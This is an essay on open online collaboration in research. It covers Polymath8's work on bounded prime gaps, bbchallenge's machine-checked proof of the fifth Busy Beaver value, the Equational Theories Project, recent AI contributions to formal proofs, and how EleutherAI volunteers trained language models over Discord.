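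Zhang's number came from a two-step argument. It starts with a set of k offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, and adds the same whole number to each. The set is called admissible if there is no prime that always divides at least one of the results. The offsets 0, 2 and 4 fail this test because one of the three results is always divisible by 3. Zhang showed that if k is at least 3.5 million, then for any admissible set, infinitely many whole numbers give two or more primes when added to the offsets. Those two primes are no further apart than the width of the set, and he had a set less than 70 million wide. Anyone who wanted a smaller gap could therefore look for a narrower set of the same size or try to make the argument work with a smaller k.

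Zhang hadn't tried to make the number small, and others were tempted to lower it. An offhand comment on a question-and-answer site brought it down to about 63.4 million, and a blog post by Scott Morrison brought it to 59,470,640. Tao made a quick calculation that gave 58,885,998 and tried to go back to his other work, but he soon returned. In June, the people commenting on Morrison's post agreed to make the effort the eighth Polymath project.

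*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections, describes what followed as a production line. Two groups improved Zhang's estimates of how evenly primes are spread, and a third combined their results. A fourth converted the combined estimate into a smaller k, and a fifth searched by computer for the narrowest admissible set of that size. An improvement by any group led to a new record, and for several weeks this happened daily. After three months the project had reached k = 632 and a gap of 4,680. Its first write-up ran to 163 pages, but no one had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

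As the participants were finishing that paper, James Maynard announced a gap of 600. He had studied closely related problems as a graduate student and had read some of the project's posts, but had planned to avoid its topic so as not to compete with it. He then returned to an old idea of his for changing the sieve, the part of the argument that picks out likely primes, and saw how to make it work. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. The new method didn't need the hardest part of Zhang's proof or of Polymath's. Maynard joined a second phase, Polymath8b, which spent about eight months improving his method and its computations and reduced the gap to 246.

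The Polymath8 group was extremely good at getting better results from a known method, but the new method that made the later gains possible came from people working alone. This is only one case, and Maynard might have been slower without the attention the project brought to the subject. Emmanuel Kowalski, a participant, endorsed the view that Polymath8 brought together many small improvements that would otherwise have appeared much more slowly, if at all.

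The record of 246 stood until August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240, the smallest possible improvement, in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Within days, Axiom Math reached 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. Weijie Su, who obtained the 186 result with an OpenAI model, said in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (Han, 2026) that going from 188 to 186 took more work than all the earlier steps. Having a clear number to lower, which had helped volunteers pool their efforts in 2013, suited AI systems at least as well in 2026, but the companies published rival results.

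### What the comment records show

In 2022 a group of researchers published statistics on Polymath projects 1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. Each had between 57 and 199 contributors, who wrote between 545 and 3,363 posts. About 10% of the contributors wrote 80% of the posts, except in Polymath4, where 20% did. Participation was heavily concentrated, though less so than in the development of the Apache web server.

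Core members replied mostly to one another, more often than the amount they wrote would explain. Occasional contributors also tended to answer one another. A newcomer could read everything Tao wrote but was less likely to get into a conversation with him than one might expect from the open format.

The number of posts per day grew as the number of active users to the power 1.46. When twice as many people took part, they wrote about 2.75 times as many posts, or 38% more each. The researchers concluded that occasional participants make the core more productive. That may be true, but a promising idea would also attract visitors and lead regulars to post more on the same day, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

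They also tried to find out who redirected the discussion. They called a post innovative if its mathematical vocabulary differed from that of earlier posts and resembled that of later ones. The most active members wrote more of these posts than their share of all posts would predict in Polymath1, 4 and 8, while peripheral members did so in Polymath5.

Polymath5 tackled the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns endless lists of +1s and −1s. Paul Erdős asked whether, for every such list, one can choose a step (a step of 3 means adding up every third term) and a stopping point that make the total as far from zero as one likes. The group, which Gowers led, simplified the problem but couldn't solve it. Tao proved in 2015 that the answer is yes, and SciLogs' *Doing maths on the internet* notes that his proof drew on Polymath5. Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, also helped by suggesting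 in a comment that the problem might be connected to something else Tao was writing about, a contribution that counting posts would greatly understate.

Post counts are a poor measure of mathematical progress for other reasons too. Some posts are about how to organise the threads, and Gowers's rules encouraged people to break one thought into several comments. In Polymath8, comments fell from about 50 a day to about 20 by the end of June, yet the participants still had difficult work to do before they reached 4,680. The vocabulary measure is not much better, since a new term can catch on without leading to any progress, and a decisive calculation may contain no new terms.

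A later programme for school and university students, inspired by Polymath, offers a more direct check. *CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) labelled ten years of the programme's forum discussions and identified 164 new results and the posts that contributed to each. Almost half of the results (81) had only one contributing post, and the median was two. Some of those single posts were probably finished proofs that a student had worked out offline, which Gowers had asked people not to do.

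Even experts struggle to spot important comments as they appear. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out comments that Polymath's participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as a computer program that worked mainly from features of the text, and the task was hard for both.

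### Why most projects ended without a paper

By 2019 there had been 16 formal Polymath projects, according to ThatsMaths' *massive collaboration in maths the polymath project* (2019), and only about six had led to peer-reviewed papers. Polymath7, one of the others, stalled after a busy start on the problem of where a heated triangle is hottest, but another mathematician used some of its ideas in a separate publication. The 2022 statistics leave out projects that people abandoned early, so they can't show what the successful ones did differently.

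The choice of problem matters. Gowers thought that nobody would share good ideas about the most famous conjectures, and that nobody would bother with very minor ones. Andrew Sutherland, who worked on the search for narrow sets in Polymath8, credited its success to a well-known problem, a number that measured progress, sub-problems that people could work on separately, and a very capable leader. But Polymath1 had no such number, and Barany points out that its organisers deliberately avoided dividing the work into independent tasks. Neither feature can be essential, at least for a group that small and expert.

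Leadership fits the record better. Gowers or Tao led each of the five projects in the 2022 statistics. Barany found that their frequent comments did much to help participants pick out the good ideas from the many posted. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The Polymath Project*, also concluded that leadership was important to Polymath1. The two leaders wrote the most comments and posted summaries about every hundred comments, according to a news report reposted by Ekonometrika (2011). People who commented only a few times still had a large influence on the result, so the leaders were not doing the mathematics alone.

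Even with Tao leading it, Polymath4 reached only a partial result in its search for a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance. Gowers and Tao also chose the problems and attracted participants, so it is hard to tell how much their day-to-day leadership added. Cranshaw and Kittur studied only Polymath1, and no similar project without leaders exists for comparison.

Even successful projects took a lot of participants' time. Tao put a long research project aside for Polymath8, and Sutherland gave it most of a summer. Kowalski found that following an open discussion on a blog took a kind of concentration he could rarely sustain for more than a few days. Barany thought that contributors' willingness to give their time may have mattered most, and that later projects succeeded or failed depending on whether both managers and contributors kept participating. This is plausible but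 hard to test, since people also stop participating when they can't make progress on a problem.

Every comment had a name and a date, so the public record showed who had posted an idea first and gave people a reason to share good ideas quickly. That record was less helpful to people who needed a job or tenure. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor without tenure, joined Polymath8 knowing that his university might not count the work when it reviewed him. Maynard, who had no permanent post, had the same concern about hiring committees, but by then he had the paper on his own discovery. We know about their concerns because they took part anyway, but nobody has counted the young mathematicians who decided not to.

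The main difficulty for newcomers was catching up. Someone fixing a program can look at the current code and ignore the arguments that led to it. In Polymath1, Nielsen wrote, it was hard to follow the work without reading much of the earlier discussion. Gowers later thought he had overlooked this, because even a small contribution required understanding the whole problem. Cranshaw and Kittur ended with suggestions for making it easier for newcomers to take part. The rule about short, tentative comments may have made catching up harder, since it produced so many of them.

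Polymath8 largely avoided this problem. Sutherland was not an expert in that kind of number theory, but he could start looking for narrow sets immediately. Wouter Castryck joined the same team after a colleague told him about the programming challenge, and later admitted that he had never understood every detail of the paper he had helped write.

The answer to Gowers's question seems to be a partial yes. A group working in public can solve a problem that doesn't split into parts, but only if its members understand the whole problem, and there may be only a handful of such people. Kloumann and colleagues compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which people solved Olympiad problems in the same way, and found that the research projects depended much more heavily on a few contributors. Kittur later told Inverse that Polymath1 had been "a bit of a perfect storm".

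### Where the leaders' standing came from

Gowers and Tao had both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and held chairs at Cambridge and UCLA. Thousands of people already read their blogs, which is how most participants heard about Polymath1 in time to join. Barany was studying at Cambridge while Gowers ran the project nearby, but he learned of it only months later, at a workshop. It seems unlikely that Tao would have joined within a day if an unknown mathematician had posted the same problem under the same rules. The project relied on reputations that universities and prize committees had spent decades establishing, and the universities paid the leaders' salaries while they moderated comments.

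Polymath8 depended on older networks in more specific ways. Tao was sceptical of the first rumours about Zhang's proof until a trusted friend told him that the *Annals* had accepted it. One of the project's most important improvements came from Kowalski, Philippe Michel and two colleagues. At a conference in France, they realised they had something useful to offer, and they settled how to include it while Michel was visiting California. But the blog complemented the conference. Michel thought that without an open project to give the improvement to, they would probably never have published it and might have forgotten about it.

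The openness brought in people whom the usual networks would have missed. Polymath's retrospective includes an undergraduate in Memphis whose class started a weekly seminar to follow the work, and several contributors from other fields. But participants could trust the final paper partly because people like Tao and Kowalski had gone through it. Kowalski checked every line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more slips. He warned that a paper of that length, by loosely organised authors who had each mastered only a part, could contain serious errors without a leader as strong as Tao. Strangers without such a leader would need another way to check each other's work, which proof assistants later provided.

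## Busy Beaver and Equational Theories: strangers working with machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Two online projects have used proof assistants to combine the work of dozens of people, many of them strangers to one another. The bbchallenge project began in 2022 and found the fifth Busy Beaver value. The Equational Theories Project began in 2024 and settled 22 million small questions in algebra.

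### How long a small program can run

The Busy Beaver problem is about Turing machines, a simple kind of computer. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, an instruction tells it what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The tape starts with a 0 in every cell. Some machines stop and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes before it stops.

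One Turing machine with two states, A and B, starts in state A on a tape of 0s and stops on its sixth step. In state A, it always writes a 1 and switches to state B, moving right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1. In state B, it stops if it reads a 1. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and returns to state A. The machine therefore writes a 1 and moves right, writes a second 1 and moves left, passes over the first 1, writes a third to its left and a fourth to the left of that, then moves right. It is now in state B reading a 1, so it stops. No two-state machine that stops when started on all 0s takes more steps, so S(2) = 6.

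Proving a value of S requires showing that every machine still running after that many steps will never stop, which can be extremely hard. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that stops only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it runs for ever would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

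The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady published the fourth in 1983, after going through long printouts of the remaining machines and deciding "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

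Two people made serious attempts. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that left 43 machines undecided, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code had no documentation. In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported settling 900 difficult machines by hand, but Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his program nor the 900 proofs. Anyone who wanted to build on either result had to trust its author or redo the work.

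### How bbchallenge found the fifth value

Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org in 2022 so that many people could share the work. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write the instructions for a five-state machine, but most don't need separate treatment. The enumeration begins with a machine that has no instructions. Whenever a machine reaches a missing instruction, the program tries every possibility and continues from each. If the first instruction moves the machine right and leaves it in state A, for example, the machine repeats that instruction forever, because every cell ahead holds a 0. The program can then ignore the 794 billion ways of filling in the other nine instructions. It also counts machines as one if they differ only in the names of their states. That leaves 181,385,789 machines.

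Contributors then wrote deciders, programs that try to settle whether a machine stops. No decider can work for every machine, so the skill is in finding ones that work for large families of machines. The first decider in the final proof checks whether a machine stops or enters a loop within 130 steps, and it settled 97% of the machines.

Most of the others look for a description of the tape that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out stopping. For example, if the two-state machine moved right instead of left after reading a 0 in state B, the cell it is on and all the cells to its right would always be 0. This is true at the start, and each step to the right keeps it true. The machine can stop only on a 1, so it would never stop. Real deciders search for much more complicated descriptions of this kind.

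No decider could settle the last thirteen machines, so each needed an individual proof. One of them, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, far too many for any computer to simulate. Another, Skelet #17, needed almost 7,000 lines of formal proof. In total, 48,379,894 machines stop, all within 47,176,870 steps, and the rest run forever.

Most of the contributors had no academic post. They were mainly students or had software-related jobs, and a majority seem to have been under 30. They lived in North America, Europe and Asia, and most had never met. Several used pseudonyms, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that welcoming anonymous contributors helped people feel at ease.

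The project's server on Discord, a chat service, had about 1,300 members, about 100 of them active in a given month. About 400 people had written some 135,000 messages there since March 2022. Typically one person or a small group worked out a new decider and then posted it for everyone else. The paper has 19 individual authors, about one for every 20 people who wrote messages, so bbchallenge also had a small core and a large periphery.

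That core relied much less on old acquaintance than Polymath1's did, which makes bbchallenge better evidence about strangers working together. The project still had some ties to institutions. A few of its authors worked at universities, and the company PRGM DEV sponsored the site. Much of its publicity came from an article in *Quanta Magazine* and from established blogs such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's.

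### From reproduction to formal proof

At first, bbchallenge accepted a decider only after someone else had written their own version and got matching results, and someone had proved in ordinary mathematical language that the method was correct. A contributor who posted a program in Rust might wait for another to rebuild it in Python. This let people rely on a stranger's work, but it took up a second person's time, and two people can misunderstand a problem in the same way.

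Nathan Fenner formally verified several deciders in 2022, and Maja Kądziołka, partly with Jason Yuen, later proved 12 of the 13 leftover cases in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). But the group thought checking the whole enumeration in a proof assistant would be too difficult and take too much computing time.

In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys surprised the group by releasing a Coq proof in three stages. The first left 82 machines undecided, the second left one, and the third completed it. The proof combined two years of the group's work with new methods by mxdys. It took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop, and a later version ran in 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

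The reproduction rule was now unnecessary. Blanchard and colleagues give no real name or employer for mxdys, and readers don't need either to accept the result. Readers who trust Coq only have to check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which fit in a 121-line file that someone who has never used Coq can read. By contrast, one of Polymath8's participants had gone through every line of its long paper.

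Experts still helped persuade other people. Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, Coq specialists at French research institutions, joined the team after the release. They helped review the statement and rule out the possibility that the proof exploited a bug in Coq. Their reputations probably made the result easier to accept, but they were vouching for a short file and a well-known program, which is much easier than vouching for an unknown person's judgement on 181 million machines.

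### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

Shortly after the announcement, Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, which used a proof assistant from its first day. The project is about rules for combining two things to get a third, as addition combines two numbers. An equational law is an equation that must hold whatever things its variables stand for. Under the commutative law, for instance, combining x with y gives the same result as combining y with x.

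One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. For example, one law says that combining anything with itself gives the same result as combining any two things. Under this law all combinations give the same result, so it implies the commutative law. A single counterexample is enough to refute an implication. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. The average of 0 and 0, averaged with 4, is 2, while 0 averaged with the average of 0 and 4 is 1. The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law.

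There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, counting laws that differ only in trivial ways as one. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which makes 22,028,942 questions. Tao launched the project in September 2024, and its participants answered the last question on 14 April 2025. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that about 37% of the implications are true. A set of 524 small multiplication tables was enough to refute almost all the false ones. One of the hardest refutations took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of formal proof.

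More than fifty people from different countries and professions contributed to the Equational Theories Project. In Polymath, human moderators had to review contributions and fit them together. Bolan and colleagues judged that moderators could not do this for more than twenty million statements. They also point out that mathematical coauthors usually know each other, share a background and check each other's drafts, which becomes impractical with more than about ten people.

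Instead, they organised the work much like an open-source project. A contributor would suggest a task in a chat channel or on GitHub, where an organiser listed it. Someone claimed the task by posting a comment, and software ensured that only one person held it at a time. That person wrote the proof in Lean, another proof assistant, and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. If the proof passed automatic checks by Lean and other programs, and then a maintainer's review, it became part of the project. In an earlier project, Tao had kept a similar list of claims by hand, which took a lot of his time.

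Other tools made it easy to join in. On one web page, anyone could type in a multiplication table and see which laws it obeyed. If the table settled an open question, the page showed how to submit it. Many contributors worked on their own part without understanding the other parts, which had rarely been possible in Polymath1.

Of the 22 million implications, Lean directly checked proofs for only 10,657 true ones and 586,925 false ones. Ordinary programs worked out the rest, using rules such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". This reasoning is simple and very unlikely to be wrong.

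The organisers had deliberately chosen a problem that suited strangers working this way better than most research problems do. It needed little advanced mathematics and divided easily into questions of every level of difficulty, so beginners could contribute and everyone could see the number of open questions fall.

### What the checker can and cannot replace

In a hub, people often rely on a result because of who produced it. A mathematician might accept a lemma from a colleague down the corridor who has been right before. That saves time, but it leaves out people nobody knows, and a trusted colleague can still be wrong. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. The checking program is small, many people have tested it, and running it again takes little effort.

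Machine checking matters because people and their tools make mistakes. Bolan and colleagues report that many of the informal proofs in their project contained serious errors. The organisers could still accept proofs from anyone, because the checker would reject any wrong ones. Without it, they might have accepted work only from people with a good record.

The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. By the usual convention, a Turing machine's halting step counts as a step. If the Coq file had left it out, the proof would have passed with an answer of 47,176,869. That mistake would be harmless, but a subtly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, an announcement from August 2026, describes AI systems settling 160 of 492 conjectures about number sequences with proofs in Lean. It warns that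 some of the formal statements, which came from earlier work, may not match the intended conjectures.

The checker also doesn't help anyone choose a problem. The founders of bbchallenge could not know that the five-state problem was solvable with their tools. The behaviour of several six-state machines, which the group calls Cryptids, depends on what look like extremely hard problems in number theory. Blanchard and colleagues think it was lucky that there were none with five states. If there had been one, the same people with the same tools might have worked for years without finishing, and few outsiders would have heard of them.

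Proof assistants also do little to make a discussion easy to follow. Motivated newcomers to bbchallenge could find something to build on, but many told the group that they felt overwhelmed by its disorder. The group had more than 20 collections of code in a dozen languages, and a chat that was active day and night. Some members became "research maintainers" who kept track of what the group had learned.

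In August 2025 Shawn Ligocki, one of the paper's authors, started a monthly digest of highlights. Ligocki (2025) explained in *TMBR* that its information comes mainly from the Discord server. A year later members were discussing how to archive the messages that the group's wiki cites as evidence, partly because Discord's search is poor. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), they had earlier rejected a full public archive because it would have changed how they talked to each other. In September a member began an archive for people who chose to be included. Informal talk seems to need some privacy online too, even in a group that withholds no results.

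The Equational Theories Project was tidier because its organisers worked hard to keep it that way. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the principal investigator and senior researchers of a large laboratory. The maintainers welcomed newcomers, repaired the automatic checks, helped people who were stuck and reviewed definitions. Bolan and colleagues concluded that they should have assembled a larger team of maintainers before the launch. With too few reviewers, for example, contributors built a theory of one kind of algebraic object before noticing that Lean's standard library already had it.

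### AI joins the work

Chatbots did little of the mathematics in either project. People in the Equational Theories Project had hoped language models would write many of the proofs, but older automated provers worked much better. The group mostly used language models to write code for its visual tools. Blanchard and colleagues report that an AI system could prove 58 of the first 100 lemmas (intermediate results) in the formal proof of S(4).

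A few months later, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in that proof with no help beyond the initial prompt, according to Stérin's *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (2026). The original proofs had been online since 2024, so the model may have learned from them, but 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. In July, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the S(5) proof from Coq into Lean. BusyBeaverWiki records that the translation was finished for all but two of the machines by 14 July and for the last by 25 July.

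AI systems now find new results as well as check old ones. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, 20 times as many as bbchallenge's members had written in over three years. Messages between agents may not be comparable to people's, but no group of volunteers could read so many.

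The proof is correct, but mathematicians dispute how OpenAI found it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that they accuse the company of having "played dirty". The dispute centres on Tristan Buckmaster's account of a meeting with OpenAI employees two days before the announcement. Buckmaster, of New York University, had just spent months on what he believed could be a life-defining proof. A formal proof doesn't record who suggested an idea first, as the dated public comments in Polymath could.

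Maintenance is moving to AI too. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents expand, repair and shorten. The archive holds 211 projects and more than 3.2 million lines of code, but has only 18 contributors. AI wrote the proofs in 102 of the projects, people wrote those in 70, and the other 39 are mixed. A new version of Lean broke 97 of the 191 projects then in the archive, and agents did much of the repair. Volunteers would find that work tedious, and old projects often decay because nobody does it. Ilin contrasts the archive with Lean's standard library, where strict human review limits growth. Someone still has to check that the archive's theorems match their descriptions, and AI reviewers have done much of that.

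### What is left for volunteers

The Busy Beaver community has kept going, and its main target is now S(6). The list of undecided six-state machines shrank by 30 in July 2026, by 65 in August and by 202 in September, leaving 797. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to AI, but people still chose which machines to work on and which tools to use. In August, a volunteer known as carrino used Claude to finish a proof about a variant of the problem. In April, another member had made a Lean proof with an AI system called Aristotle, and mxdys used language models to produce a version in Coq, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)*.

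The Busy Beaver community depends heavily on mxdys, who releases the official lists of undecided machines and confirms many other people's results. Formal proofs make this less risky, since anyone can rerun them if mxdys leaves. But the community would still lose mxdys's sense of which method might work on which machine.

Members also invent new problems. In August and September they defined versions of the Busy Beaver function for several other simple models of computation. One member introduced a new programming language on 8 September, and by the next day two others had found record-setting programs in it for lengths 1 to 16. Members argued at length about which machines should count as Cryptids. Two had bet on whether there would be a Cryptid below a certain size in another model, and in August the loser gave 50 New Zealand dollars to charity. AI could probably help with most of this,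 but people do it because they enjoy it and like the company, and those reasons would remain even with a faster solver. Volunteers may lose the satisfaction of being first, though, and we don't yet know how many will stay without it.

After a proof is known to be correct, people also need to understand it. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper to give people a readable version of a proof that a computer had already accepted. Bolan and colleagues suspect that using automated provers early made them miss more interesting arguments that people could have followed. AI can also write explanations, but someone has to want them and notice when they don't explain anything.

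AI might also make large discussions easier to join. Gowers is on the team for Polymath Plus, a platform on which AI would manage discussions, suggest ideas and check proofs, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*. If it works, newcomers could ask what the group has already tried instead of reading thousands of messages, which is one of the main obstacles in both Polymath1 and bbchallenge.

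The greater danger may be to the habit of sharing unfinished work. Volunteers could build on each other's ideas because people posted them early, but a company can read the same posts and solve the problem first. Stuff reported that Tao has warned that researchers may stop sharing promising work if AI companies chase every rumour of progress. Money also matters more in such a race than it did in 2009. In the experiment on number sequences, the best model settled 30% of the conjectures on a budget of $50 per attempt, which many hobbyists could afford for a problem or two. But Willison estimated that the output from OpenAI's whole September effort, which covered several famous problems, would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra.

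## EleutherAI: volunteers who trained language models over Discord

EleutherAI is a research group that began on a public Discord server in July 2020 and still does most of its work there. Within two years its unpaid members had released several language models, each the largest of its kind that anyone could download at the time. Training a large language model takes hundreds of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, whereas the Busy Beaver volunteers could check their final proof on a laptop. EleutherAI's history therefore shows how far an online community can get with research that depends on expensive equipment.

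### From a half-serious message to GPT-NeoX-20B

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only people OpenAI approved could use it, and outsiders could not examine the model itself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts its training cost at $4.6 million.

Connor Leahy, who had once worked on a large model, saw a paper that seemed to bring such models within reach of outsiders. He posted a half-serious message about it on someone else's Discord server, and another member answered, "this but unironically". That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up their own server. They wrote in EleutherAI's account of its first year that they hadn't expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. Most of the people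 who joined had never met each other or went by pseudonyms. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

The group's first big product was the Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes of scientific papers, computer code, encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Members spent months assembling it because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. Volunteers could divide this work easily. Laurence Golding, a bored web developer who found the group through a Reddit post, spent the month after he joined collecting and processing text. The group published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021.

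Members trained their first models on Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, using software that several of them came to hate. The two GPT-Neo models had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The group thought of them as practice and left them in storage for months before releasing them in March 2021. The group was surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-J-6B followed in June, with six billion parameters, and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size.

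A global chip shortage delayed the next model. In January 2021 CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had promised the group a cluster of GPUs (graphics processors, which also suit machine learning), but the group did not get it until the second half of the year. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, members then needed two weeks of trial and error to get the cluster working. They had also forgotten about storage, and realised after starting the run that the disk was too small for all the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) they wanted to keep. Someone had to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand, and the run crashed more than once because nobody remembered to do it.

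The volunteers had planned to stop after about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3. But the model was still improving, and no employer held them to the original end date, so they continued to 400 billion. They also left the run's progress charts open to the public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. The first to notice seems to have been an anonymous user of the message board 4chan.

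EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B on 9 February 2022. With 20 billion parameters, it was the largest language model anyone could freely download, but it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI never trained the full-size copy of GPT-3 it had set out to make.

Each project had a small core. Phang and colleagues cite 12 authors for the Pile, 17 for GPT-NeoX-20B and two, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, for GPT-J-6B. These counts leave out people who answered questions or cleaned up a file or two, but the two larger ones are close to Apache's core of 15 and bbchallenge's 19 authors.

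### How a project formed

Anyone could join the server, and anyone who considered themselves a member counted as one. Some channels were for general talk and others for particular projects, and nearly all were open to everyone. Members communicated almost entirely in writing, and used voice chat mainly for reading groups and a weekly social call.

According to Phang and colleagues, a project usually began when someone reacted in a public channel to a new paper or to a question left over from earlier work. That person often ran the first experiments alone. If the results looked promising and others were interested, they recruited volunteers. Once the group had worked out what the project would involve, it could ask for time on EleutherAI's shared computers and might get its own channel. Other members dropped in to read updates and sometimes fixed bugs.

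EleutherAI was much more loosely organised than the Equational Theories Project, where organisers listed tasks and software recorded who had claimed each one. Nobody at EleutherAI handed out tasks, so a person had to spot something worth doing and persuade others to help. This suited confident programmers better than people waiting to be told how to help.

The open channels did produce unplanned meetings of the kind that Glaeser thought digital tools could not provide. Jason Phang, a doctoral student at New York University, called the server a replacement for water cooler conversations. Janko Prester, who designed user interfaces, found that machine learning engineers needed JavaScript but disliked writing it, which got him onto some of the group's projects. Two other members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, began working together on a copy of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting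 the shapes of proteins. Biologists and chemists joined their channel, and by June 2021 it had grown enough to move to a separate server.

### Who supplied the computers

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For GPT-NeoX-20B, that is 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion, or 48 billion trillion operations. A good home graphics card of the time, doing 30 trillion operations a second, would have taken about 50 years. A full-size copy of GPT-3 would have taken six to seven times as much arithmetic.

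Fifty volunteers with one card each couldn't have finished the job in a year just by splitting it up. In the usual method, chips that share a training run have to combine their adjustments after every step. At two bytes for each of 20 billion parameters, the adjustments come to 40 gigabytes, which would take nearly four and a half hours to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits a second, and training takes many thousands of steps. Researchers have since found ways to exchange results much less often, but in 2021 the practical option was a cluster of chips in one place with very fast links between them.

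EleutherAI therefore had scattered volunteers but centralised computers. Leahy had free access to TPUs through Google's TPU Research Cloud because of his earlier work on GPT-2. Analytics India Magazine reports that the programme lets researchers apply for clusters of more than 1,000 TPU devices. Applicants don't need to be near Google, but they do have to convince the company to give them access, which Leahy had done before EleutherAI existed.

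CoreWeave agreed to lend EleutherAI the GPUs. In return, the group would thank it prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the parameters. EleutherAI told its members that neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave still stood to benefit, because when the group announced GPT-NeoX-20B, it directed people who wanted to try the model immediately to a new service run by CoreWeave and another company, Anlatan. Wes Brown, a specialist in high-performance computing who had been working with Anlatan, helped with the cluster's network.

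Shared facilities are one of the seven things a research hub provides. EleutherAI's volunteers could use a computing cluster remotely, so they didn't need to live near it, but they did need a company willing to lend them one. Without that, EleutherAI could still have built the Pile and discussed papers, but it could not have trained GPT-NeoX-20B. Any volunteer project that trains large models depends on such a donor and its schedule. The chip shortage delayed EleutherAI's biggest model for months, and the volunteers could do nothing about it.

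### What the group gained and lost by working in public

Phang and colleagues, all members of EleutherAI, wrote their 2022 paper to persuade other groups to work in the open. They credit much of EleutherAI's success to its openness, though they had no similar closed group to compare it with.

Because EleutherAI's volunteers wrote nearly everything down, people on opposite sides of the world could work on the same problem without being awake at the same time, and newcomers could search old conversations to see how a project had really gone. Discord began as a place for people who play games, and the tone was light. Phang and colleagues think this made researchers more willing to mention half-supported guesses and failed experiments. Journals rarely print failed experiments, although knowing about them can save another researcher weeks. Researchers could find in EleutherAI's archive some of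 the same knowledge that people in a hub pick up over lunch.

Outsiders could also get started quickly. Phang and colleagues report that people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it presumably leaves out people who gave up in their first week. In 2025 members noticed that many newcomers without research experience wanted to help, but the server had no way to get them started. EleutherAI's website now asks people who are still learning about AI research mainly to watch.

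The costs were equally practical. Volunteers who had been enthusiastic about a project lost interest, delivered their part late or never delivered it. Other researchers could also take an idea from the server and publish it first, and a company with more chips could test it sooner. Members tried to establish that they had been first by citing their own tweets and blogging about results they never wrote up formally, but this didn't always work. The group decided that losing some credit was a price worth paying. (It also worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information.)

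The volunteers also had no equivalent of a proof assistant to check their work. When they announced GPT-NeoX-20B, they reported that it did worse on standard tests than a rival with 13 billion parameters. A bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model had caused the poor results, but people were still asking long afterwards why the model was disappointing. EleutherAI's members also found that small changes to a test could greatly change a model's score. On one multiple-choice exam, they could score a model by the probability it gave either to the letter of the correct answer or to the answer's full text. Switching to the full text raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion.

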